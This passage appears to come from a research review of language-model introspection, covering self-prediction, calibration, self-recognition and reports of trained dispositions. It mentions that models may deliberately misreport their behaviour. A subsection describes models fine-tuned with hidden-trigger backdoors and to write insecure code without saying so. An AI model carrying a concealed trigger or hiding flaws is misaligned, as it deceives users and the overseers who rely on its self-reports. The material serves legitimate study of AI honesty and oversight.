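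If models knew their true rates and were hiding them, a less incriminating question might get them to reveal those rates. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show. They asked the question with and without the sensitive behaviour on the list and took the difference. Across six smaller models and four evaluations, the correlation between this difference and actual behaviour was 0.00. One slang phrasing drew informative answers about forbidden tools from one model but failed on the others. These results make it less likely that the models are simply reluctant to admit the behaviour, though they cannot rule out deliberate misreporting.

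Larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves from a description. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models. The margin of error runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the comparison could have missed a real improvement. Across all twelve entries, self-prediction from a description tended to rise with exam accuracy, but the trend was not statistically significant. Where the larger models improved, their answers about AI in general usually improved too.

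### Training changes the behaviour it describes

A developer might try to fix this by training a model on a record of its own behaviour. But training changes the weights that produce that behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of a certain kind of statement, and a developer trains it to report "80%". If the training also lowers its rate of agreement to 65%, the report is wrong. Training it to report "65%" might change the rate again.

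Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Write $B(M)$ for the behaviour of model $M$, and $F(M_0, y)$ for the result of training the original model $M_0$ to report behaviour $y$. One round of training gives

$$M_1 = F(M_0, B(M_0))$$

This model has learned to report $B(M_0)$, but it behaves according to $B(M_1)$. An accurate result would be a model $M^*$ whose behaviour is the same as the behaviour it was trained to report:

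$$M^* = F(M_0, B(M^*))$$

To measure the problem, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their answers to questions about their own traits. They studied the models' bias towards "yes", which is how much more often a model claims a trait when doing so requires answering "yes" rather than "no". After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated somewhat more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Gemma-4-31B's behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions matched its old and new behaviour about equally well.

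Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed the most. Blandfort and Pawar write that the model partly describes its old self, but the correlations they publish show that its self-description matches its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). A change in behaviour therefore makes the old record unreliable for checking a model's self-description, but the self-description does not always become outdated. Evaluators can address this by measuring the behaviour again after training, as Binder and colleagues partly did when they trained M2 on the behaviour of the already trained M1.

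Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After training, Gemma's self-prediction correlation on demographic bias rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12, because Gemma now behaved more like them. Blandfort and Pawar subtract that increase and count only the remaining 0.29 as specific to Gemma. No kind of training improved self-prediction broadly across the evaluations.

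They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training method on four models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting features of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But when the models predicted their rates from a description, the average correlation rose only from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen. Training a model to predict its next answer evidently teaches it little about how it tends to behave.

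### Self-access or similarity

Models may predict their own single answers better than other models do even without being trained for this. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report such an advantage in *Me, Myself, and π*. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. The model has to predict a particular word of its coming answer, predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identify which prompt wording produced a given text, and guess a secret word from clues that another copy of it wrote. On average, models scored better on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own policy, meaning the way they choose their outputs.

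Some tasks support this better than others. Good clues help any reader, and almost every model guessed more than 90% of the secret words, which leaves little room for an advantage. In the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would decide after reasoning was closer to its eventual decision than its immediate choice was. But Naphade and colleagues suggest, from an analysis of a smaller model, that asking for the prediction makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. That alone could bring its answer closer to a reasoned one.

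A model can get better at predicting its own answers without being trained to predict them. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a randomly chosen word. Afterwards, it was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although that question had never appeared in training. The model had learned to associate each prompt with a word, and that association was enough both to produce the word and to predict it.

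Naphade and colleagues also did not control for similarity between models. A model is more like itself than like any other model, so it may predict itself best for the same reason that it would predict a very similar model well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this objection against Binder and colleagues and tests it on 21 open models, including some that differ only in the random seed used to initialise training.

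They used pairs of sentences that were nearly identical, one grammatical and one not. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so its preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ can be measured without asking it anything:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Song and colleagues asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model has access to its own preferences, its replies should match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences better than they match those assigned by a very similar model. They found no such effect after controlling for similarity, and got the same result when the models had to choose between two possible next words.

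The study's statistical control is less decisive than it seems, because it could miss accurate self-reports. Suppose a model's replies reproduced its own preferences perfectly. Their correlation with another model's preferences would then equal the correlation between the two models' preferences, which is one of the study's measures of similarity. The analysis would attribute everything to similarity and show no extra effect for the model itself.

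The simple correlations are better evidence. On grammar, no model's replies had a correlation above 0.25 with any model's probabilities, including its own. The correlation with a model's own probabilities was only about 0.03 higher than with an unrelated model's, and not significantly higher than with a related model's. These models could answer questions about grammar well, but their answers were only weakly related to their own probabilities. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

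The objection still applies to the positive results. GPT-4o and Llama may organise what they learn differently, so M1 could generalise better from examples of its own behaviour simply because it already computes the relevant features. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this does not show they are aware of their own processing. A better test would train a near-copy of M1 on M1's behaviour. If the copy predicted M1 equally well, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage.

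Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more helpful than those of other models, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. All the other models came from different families, so this comparison also cannot show whether a closely related model's explanations would have been as helpful.

### One answer or a rate across situations

The positive and negative results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies test different kinds of prediction. Binder and colleagues ask models for a simple feature of one short answer, with the prompt in view. Blandfort and Pawar ask how often something happens across many situations. They suggest that the first kind of fact is present in the model's activations while it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect it to the reply. A rate is not present in any single run of the network, so training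 could teach it only as a memorised fact, which would explain why the gains did not spread. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not examine any activations.

That explanation cannot account for all their results. When they showed models the exact items, they asked about each one separately and averaged up to 20 predictions per condition. A model that could simulate its own answers should have done well, at least when the items needed only short replies. Yet the models did no better than when the question was about AI in general. Training on single answers did not reliably help either. Llama's correlation rose from +0.45 to +0.50, but Gemma's fell from +0.20 to +0.14.

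Models may be simulating an answer without treating it as information about themselves. In a preliminary analysis, Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to predict how other, named models would do on exam questions. The predictions correlated more with the predictor's own results (+0.28) than with those of the model it was asked about (+0.21). Apparently, a model starts to answer a question when it reads it, and this affects its prediction whichever model the prediction is about.

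If so, a question about "AI in general" is an imperfect control, because a model could answer it by predicting its own behaviour. The two questions would then predict the model's behaviour equally well even though the model was using privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of each model's answers with other models' behaviour helps address this problem. Answers based on self-simulation should match the model's own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, but the advantage was only +0.02, which suggests that self-simulation contributed little.

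Some of the findings conflict even on similar questions. Binder and colleagues found no own-model advantage in predicting whether a hint or an objection would change an answer, and Karvonen and colleagues found none for edits to prompts more generally. But a 2026 study by Belinda Li and others, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, did find one for hints. Zeng and colleagues' swap test also gave mixed results. An own-model advantage therefore seems to depend on the models and the training, as well as on whether the question concerns one answer or many.

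Testing for an own-model advantage can also miss self-knowledge. Two models that behave identically will predict each other as well as they predict themselves, even if each has full access to its own states.

The usefulness of a model's advantage in predicting itself depends partly on how hard it is to get the same information another way. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as having to be more reliable than a process that a third party could use with the same computation or less. If the third party may run the model, predicting the second letter of an answer would fail this test, because running the prompt once and reading off the letter takes about the same computation and is more reliable. Measuring how often a model breaks rules over long tasks takes far more computation, so even a moderately accurate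 self-report could be useful.

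## What models know of their own competence and identity

People often ask a model questions because they don't know the answers, so it would help if the model could also estimate how likely it is to be right. Researchers test this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

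$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here ECE is the expected calibration error, $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 45 of the first 50 right and 30 of the other 50. The table compares three ways it might state its confidence. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

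| Confidence on the first 50 | Confidence on the other 50 | Calibration error | Chance of ranking right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the model is overconfident but separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it does in the first row. A developer could correct the overconfidence by rescaling its confidence figures. In the third row, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help anyone decide which answers to check. A model can therefore have a low calibration error even if its confidence figures reflect only its average score.

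Most later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They measured confidence in three ways. On multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option, and found that large models were well calibrated when the questions had a suitable format. On open questions, they showed the model one of its own answers and recorded the probability it gave to that answer being true. Finally, they trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, without first proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the estimates were less well calibrated there. The estimates also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text.

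The first two measures need not involve self-modelling, because a model can judge whether an answer is true without considering who gave it. The third comes closer to requiring it, but a model could do well by learning which questions are generally hard for language models. Blandfort and Pawar found that nearly all the reliable variation in exam accuracy between subjects was common to the models they tested, so this general knowledge would help a model considerably on the third measure.

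More recent tests have had mixed results. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, the newest from 2025, on 15 abilities that it groups under "awareness". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, with 66.1 out of 100. The researchers also gave a smaller set of questions to 36 people in three groups (high-school students, PhD students and engineers). The best model slightly outscored all three groups overall, but on metacognition, which includes calibration, even the lowest-scoring group beat the median model by 18.1%.

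The gap on self-awareness was 50.6%, but this figure is hard to interpret. People's scores could vary on only one of the four self-awareness tasks, because Li and colleagues left two out of the human test and, after a pilot, fixed the human score on a third, recognising one's own writing, at 100%. In the remaining task, a model answers a question and then answers yes or no to whether it knows how to solve it. It scores a point for a correct answer followed by yes, or a wrong answer followed by no. The questions come from two very hard test sets, and a model that got only 20% of them right could score 80% by always answering no.

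### Letting an animal decline the test

Models can imitate expressions of doubt, so some researchers test whether models act on their confidence and ignore what they say about it. The method comes from research on animals, which cannot report how sure they are.

In 2001, the psychologist Robert Hampton showed monkeys an image and, after a delay, had them pick it out from four. Before the four images appeared, the monkey could usually choose to take the test or decline it, but on some trials it had to take the test. A correct choice earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a guaranteed but less attractive food pellet. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on those they had to take, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown no image. Because they decided before seeing the four images, they could not simply have been reacting to a confusing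 display.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that such choices don't require thinking about one's own mind. A monkey with a weak memory expects little from the test, so the certain pellet is more attractive. The memory's weakness can affect the monkey's choice without the monkey representing the memory as weak. Singh and colleagues draw the same distinction between using an internal state and representing it.

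J. David Smith and colleagues reply that simple learned habits cannot explain all the results. In one of their studies, a monkey continued to decline the hard trials even when it got feedback only after a block of trials, which made it difficult to learn which individual stimuli led to rewards. Hampton himself has warned that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of choices, such as responding to visible signs of difficulty or to the animal's own hesitation. The experiments give good evidence that the choice depends on something inside the animal, but whether this amounts to metacognition is still disputed.

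Language models pose a further difficulty because their training data includes a lot of text about which questions people find hard. A model might decline a question about quantum chemistry because such questions have a reputation for being difficult, even if it would have answered correctly.

### Answering or delegating

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the animal tests into two games for models released since early 2024. He used difficult science questions and obscure factual questions, both in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. He first had each model answer all the questions to establish which ones it could answer correctly.

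In the Delegate Game, the model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and aims for the two of them to get as many right as possible. The prompt begins with a record of 50 earlier questions, which shows whether the teammate got each one right but gives no feedback on the model's own answers. The model can therefore use the record to judge its teammate's ability, but must judge its own ability some other way.

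Suppose the model would answer half the questions correctly and the teammate gets 60% of any kind of question right. If the model answers only the questions it would get right and delegates the rest, the team gets 50 + 30 = 80 of every 100 questions right. If it delegates at random, the team can expect at most 60.

Ackerman measured how well the model's success on a question in the first test predicted its decision to answer it in the game. To remove the effect of visible cues, he controlled statistically for:

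- the subject of the question, or the kind of answer it called for;
- how difficult people had rated it, where the dataset included ratings;
- its length and its share of non-alphabetic characters;
- for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get it right.

Many models tended to answer the questions they knew and delegate the rest, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation never exceeded about 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on fewer models, the effect was significant on all four sets for Grok 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model. Gemini models did comparatively badly, and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

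This measure may underestimate the models, because a model can use its confidence sensibly and still fail if that confidence is a poor guide to the truth. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were indeed only a moderate guide. The chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one ranged from 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared the decision to delegate with the model's original uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its probabilities $p_i$ for the answer options:

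$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of a model's answer probabilities is close to zero when one option has nearly all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The correlation between entropy and delegation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. A model cannot use its final probabilities before it has produced them, but Ackerman suggests that an earlier signal in the network may correspond to them.

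Even a model with a good signal can use it badly by delegating too much or too little. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some hardly ever delegated even when the record showed that the teammate was always right. OpenAI's models were nearly always too ready to answer, and GPT-5 was the most extreme. Grok 3 was too ready to delegate. In the interim report, the same general pattern appeared in a version with no teammate, where the model could pass, so a poor estimate of the teammate's ability doesn't explain it. Ackerman suspects that these tendencies come from post-training.

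Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more when a question called for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation marked questions on which the model tended to do well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

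None of Ackerman's controls measures how other language models did on each question. A model could have learned that AI systems often get a certain kind of question wrong, even one that looks easy to people, and delegated those questions for that reason. Replacing the model's own record of right and wrong answers with another model's would show how much of the correlation is specific to the model making the choice.

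### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

It is possible to know that one can answer a question without knowing what one would say, which Ackerman compares to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. His Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would say. The model sees a question it answered in an earlier test, with its answer blanked out. Ackerman tells the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and that it must choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and then say something else.

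Some answers change merely because the prompt has changed. To allow for this, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the prompt said that the answer had been lost in transmission and the model should choose again. He then calculated how much of the remaining room for change the model had used:

$$\text{normalised lift} = \frac{\text{change rate in the game} - \text{neutral change rate}}{1 - \text{neutral change rate}}$$

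If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. Many models had a positive lift, and newer and larger models generally scored higher. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model might get a positive lift without predicting its answer, so Ackerman considered three other strategies:

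- It might choose at random. In that case, its accuracy on questions it had originally got wrong should be no better than chance, but nearly all the models beat chance.
- It might pick an option it considers implausible. It should then rarely choose the option it had ranked second in the first test. But when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it chose that option 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones, compared with 33% by chance.
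- It might add randomness to its choice. This should raise the entropy of its probabilities, as happened with Grok 3 and Qwen 3 but not with GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. One small Gemini model passed them all only on the science questions. Ackerman could run the full analysis only on models whose probabilities are available, which excluded most of the Claude models. The earlier interim report was more sceptical, suggesting that most of the successful models were compensating for an inability to predict themselves.

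These checks don't exclude another strategy. Anyone told that a multiple-choice answer was wrong has reason to distrust the most tempting option, whoever gave the answer. A model that reasoned this way would switch to its second choice, do better than chance on questions it had got wrong and add no randomness. The natural control would be to tell the model that somebody else's answer was wrong. If its answers changed just as often, the game would be measuring its judgement of which options are tempting rather than its knowledge of itself.

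One of Ackerman's own results also fits poorly with self-simulation. The models changed their answers more often when they had originally been uncertain, whereas a model that can predict its own answer should find that answer easiest to avoid when it was sure of it. Ackerman concludes that the abilities in both games are real but limited and dependent on context. Different models did well in each game, which suggests to him that the two abilities are separate and that post-training affects both.

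### Knowing facts and knowing whom they concern

A model can know everything about a system without knowing that it is that system. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), Francis Rhys Ward gives the example of an AI that knows that certain systems should send their users regular updates, but sends none because it doesn't know that it is one of those systems. Philosophers call the knowledge it lacks self-locating knowledge. This knowledge affects what a system does, so evaluators can look for it with behavioural tests.

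In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues built the first large test of this kind, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions. Some ask for facts about the model, such as who made it. Others ask which of several actions it could really carry out, or whether it is currently being tested. In one group of tasks, the prompt contains different instructions for different models, and the model has to follow its own.

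All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Chat models outscored the base models they came from, but not on general knowledge. This makes sense if much of a model's identity comes from post-training.

Li and colleagues took several of their tasks from this dataset and added one on the stability of a model's self-image. They asked questions such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" ten times each and scored how consistent the answers were. Ten identical answers score 1, and an even split between two flavours scores 0.5. Since no answer counts as false, a model with a fixed persona scores well whether or not that persona is accurate. Consistency scores tended to fall as overall awareness scores rose.

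Some questions about identity have more than one reasonable answer. According to *The Artificial Self*, AI systems can identify with a set of weights, a persona or a whole family of models, and telling a system which identity to adopt can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A model that calls itself "Claude" may therefore answer correctly at one of these levels without answering at another. Questions about its version are less ambiguous.

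### Recognising its own writing

Another test of identity is whether a model can recognise its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues gave models pairs of summaries, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model. GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, two weaker models exceeded 90%. Christopher Ackerman and Panickssery later found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its own writing from human writing but the base version could not. They concluded that the chat model had probably become familiar with its own style during post-training.

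*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly failed to recognise their own writing or that of other models. Ten models from 2025 each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then judged the full set in two tasks. In one, the model said whether it had written the text, and in the other it chose the author from a list of all ten.

A model that always denied authorship in the first task would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok hardly ever claimed a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. But these averages don't prove that the models failed to recognise themselves. A model that claimed half of its own texts and a quarter of everyone else's would be right only 72.5% of the time, even though it was twice as likely to claim a text it had written.

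The results of the second task are harder to explain away. The models named the right author only 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and on the longer texts only four of the ten ever named themselves. They attributed 97.7% of those texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these famous families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the assumption that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

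The two sets of results are compatible because the tests were different. A model that has to choose between two texts cannot decline to claim authorship out of modesty, as GPT-5 seems to have done when it reasoned that it should not do so without being certain. Its beliefs about which models exist, or which write best, also matter less. But telling Bai and colleagues' models that one of the ten had written the text did not change the main results, so confusion about the possible authors cannot alone explain their failure.

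Current models are much better at identifying authors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 can tell almost perfectly which of the three biggest labs a text came from. Their success in naming the exact model depends on how long that model has been public. This suggests that they recognise a model's style from published examples, which doesn't require being that model. A newly released model would have had few examples of its own writing to learn from.

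Researchers often compare such tests with the mirror test that Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. He put a red mark on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, and after waking they used a mirror to find and touch it. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) proposed variants of this test as a milestone for machine intelligence. But a chimpanzee can see its reflection move when it does, while a model reading a finished text gets no such response and has to judge by style alone.

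In the blog post *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?*, Pascal (2026) argues that text versions of the mirror test copy the wrong feature of the original. Dogs fail the mirror test, but they rely mainly on smell, so the researcher Alexandra Horowitz gave them their own scent, both plain and mixed with aniseed oil. The dogs investigated the altered scent longer than anything else in the experiment. Pascal takes this as evidence that dogs compare a smell with an expectation of how they themselves should smell. An equivalent test for a model would involve altering its own words in a conversation and checking whether it notices. But a model could detect a sudden change of style in anybody's writing, so the test would need a comparison with altered text by another author.

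### Which version, and how capable

In the most recent test of identity, *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were and let them give several weighted guesses. He left out the system prompt, the hidden instructions that usually tell a chatbot its name and version. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (for example, the small Haiku or the large Opus) or their version (for example, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5).

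The models also misjudged their abilities. Variengien asked them to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to rank models by general ability, and recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves about the same score, although Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of the index.

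Variengien then gave the models access to the web and let them write and run code to test themselves. The models barely changed their estimates, and when they did, it was mostly because they had worked out when their training data ended and concluded that they must be a model released after that date. A model can make that inference without access to its own states.

These are quick experiments, as Variengien notes, and some of the failures have less interesting explanations. A developer may not have trained the model to state its version, since the system prompt supplies it. The index is an unusual scale, and a model could place itself wrongly on it while knowing well which tasks it can do. The failure to update is more informative, but a model might run poor tests on itself, or solve a hard problem without realising that earlier models could not.

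Variengien's explanation is that models learn about themselves mainly from external sources. Their training text describes earlier models at length but can contain little about a model that did not exist when the text was written. A model that judges its ability by its predecessors' will underestimate itself when progress is fast. GPT-5's belief that GPT-5 did not exist fits this pattern. Even training on millions of difficult tasks doesn't seem to correct the problem, because ordinary training doesn't reward self-prediction.

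Models may do somewhat better in the Delegate Game because the relevant information is already in their activations when they process the question, as Blandfort and Pawar suggested for predictions of single answers. Information about a model's version and its rank among other models has to come from training, the prompt or inference from the model's own results.

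## Reports of dispositions acquired in training

A model asked about its ordinary behaviour can often answer correctly from general knowledge about AI. Experimenters can rule this out by giving the model a new disposition and then asking about it. Suppose they train one copy of a model to take risks and another to avoid them. If both copies relied on general knowledge, they would describe themselves the same way. A difference between their answers has to come from the training, so there is less need to compare them with answers about AI in general. The experimenters also know what an accurate report would be, because they chose the disposition.

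### Risky choices and insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this design in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. In one dataset, the model chose between options such as a sure payment and a 50% chance of a larger one. They trained some models to always take the risk and others to always play safe, but no example labelled an option as risky. In another dataset, the model wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. In a third, it played a game called Make Me Say, in which it had to get the other person to say a secret word without using the word itself.

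The researchers then questioned the models in new conversations that contained no examples of the behaviour. Although no training example had shown a model describing itself, models trained on risky choices tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained on insecure code tended to say that their code was insecure.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments on open models. The table shows how often the models' answers matched their training.

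| Trained behaviour | Model | One of the questions | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | Does it prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Does it write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | Which of ten words does it want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | The same, with "spring" as the target | 68% |

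These figures would be more informative if Bozoukov and colleagues had also reported how the same models answered before training. Some of the questions also make the answer easier to guess. One tells the model that it was fine-tuned on lottery choices and asks which way it now leans, which leaves only two likely answers. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the word game results, since the model must produce a particular word or its definition.

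### Behaviour with a hidden trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. For example, a model might take risks when it sees the trigger and avoid them otherwise. When asked multiple-choice questions without the trigger, the models could sometimes recognise that they had a backdoor. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on similar data in which the trigger and the behaviour were unrelated, because any odd fine-tuning might make a model more willing to agree that it behaves oddly.

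The models could not name the trigger when asked an open-ended question. The likely reason is the "reversal curse", which means that language models that have learned that A leads to B tend to fail when asked what leads to B. Backdoor training always runs from the trigger to the behaviour, while a question about the trigger runs the other way. Adding training examples in reverse order helped GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B name the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the same method barely helped two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, even when each had 200 guesses.

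The multiple-choice result may not be robust either. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only after a trigger. The trained model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples, but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a backdoor.

### Random preferences

Attitude to risk has only two obvious values, so a crude shift in what a model says could produce the right answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the right answer much more specific. They used 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options. The character always chose the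 option with the higher total:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on an attribute and $x_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. If Macbeth's weight is −80 for ceiling height and +20 for floor area, he will usually take the condo with lower ceilings even if it is smaller.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were applying. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had largely worked.

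In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a decision as one of the characters, but to report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. They averaged ten reports per character. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those the fine-tuned model used in its choices.

| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
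| The model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation the researchers know of in comparable studies of people is about 0.80. A correlation of 0.54 is much lower and means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

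Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense or learned them from pre-training text. For example, a character was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The models also could not have worked out the weights by rereading their own choices, because those choices were in other conversations. The original models scored near zero, which shows that leftover ordinary preferences contributed little.

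In a third experiment, the models made choices for 100 new characters without any training on their preferences. Training in accurate reporting raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned more than the weights they saw in training. But these preferences were not set by random weights, so common sense could again have guided both the choices and the reports. Another model might have guessed the preferences just as well, but Plunkett and colleagues did not test one.

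It is also unclear whether the reports concern the model at all, since the preferences belong to Macbeth and Thor. Language models can often describe a rule that is only implicit in their training examples. Wang and colleagues studied two such cases. A model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and known cities could identify the city, and a model trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could describe the function. Neither case involves self-knowledge, and reporting Macbeth's weights may draw on the same general ability.

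### Does the report depend on the disposition?

Training a model on risky choices could make it choose risky options and, separately, store the fact that it is risk-seeking. The model could later retrieve that fact and give an accurate report without monitoring how it makes decisions. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the general problem that when an experimenter changes an internal state and the model's report changes too, the intervention may have changed the report by a route that bypasses the state. Betley et al. and Plunkett et al. acknowledge that their own results leave this possibility open.

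The difference matters most in situations that the training did not cover. Suppose a model trained on lotteries has stored the fact that it is risk-seeking, but still gives cautious medical advice. If it is asked how it would advise a patient, it may retrieve the stored fact and answer wrongly. A report that depended on the model's actual decision process would be more likely to be right. Morris and Plunkett argue that the mechanism matters because no training can store a correct fact for every situation.

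#### Training a single vector

Wang and colleagues provide some of the most informative evidence on the mechanism. They left the weights of Gemma 3 12B unchanged and trained only a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the activations at one layer just before the model answered. They trained it only on risky or safe choices. With the vector added, the model also reported the matching attitude to risk, at least as reliably as after ordinary fine-tuning. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results with insecure code and the word game.

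Even ordinary fine-tuning seems to do something similar. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. The adapter pushed the activations in almost the same direction whether the model was reading a lottery question or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. To interpret this direction, they checked which words it favoured. For a model trained to play safe, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

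*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the bias-vector result as a sign that reports of dispositions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The result counts against the simplest version of the stored-fact objection, because the original weights contain no new fact about the model and removing the vector restores the original model. The report therefore depends on something present in the activations while the model answers.

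But Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the vector activates a representation of risk which the model already has and uses in many of its processes. This would make the model more likely both to choose risky options in a lottery and to use words such as "risky" when describing itself. The choice and the report would then have a common cause, and neither would involve the model examining its own decisions. Researchers could test this by keeping the vector in place and asking the model about somebody else's attitude to risk. If it also described an average person as a gambler, its accurate self-description would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

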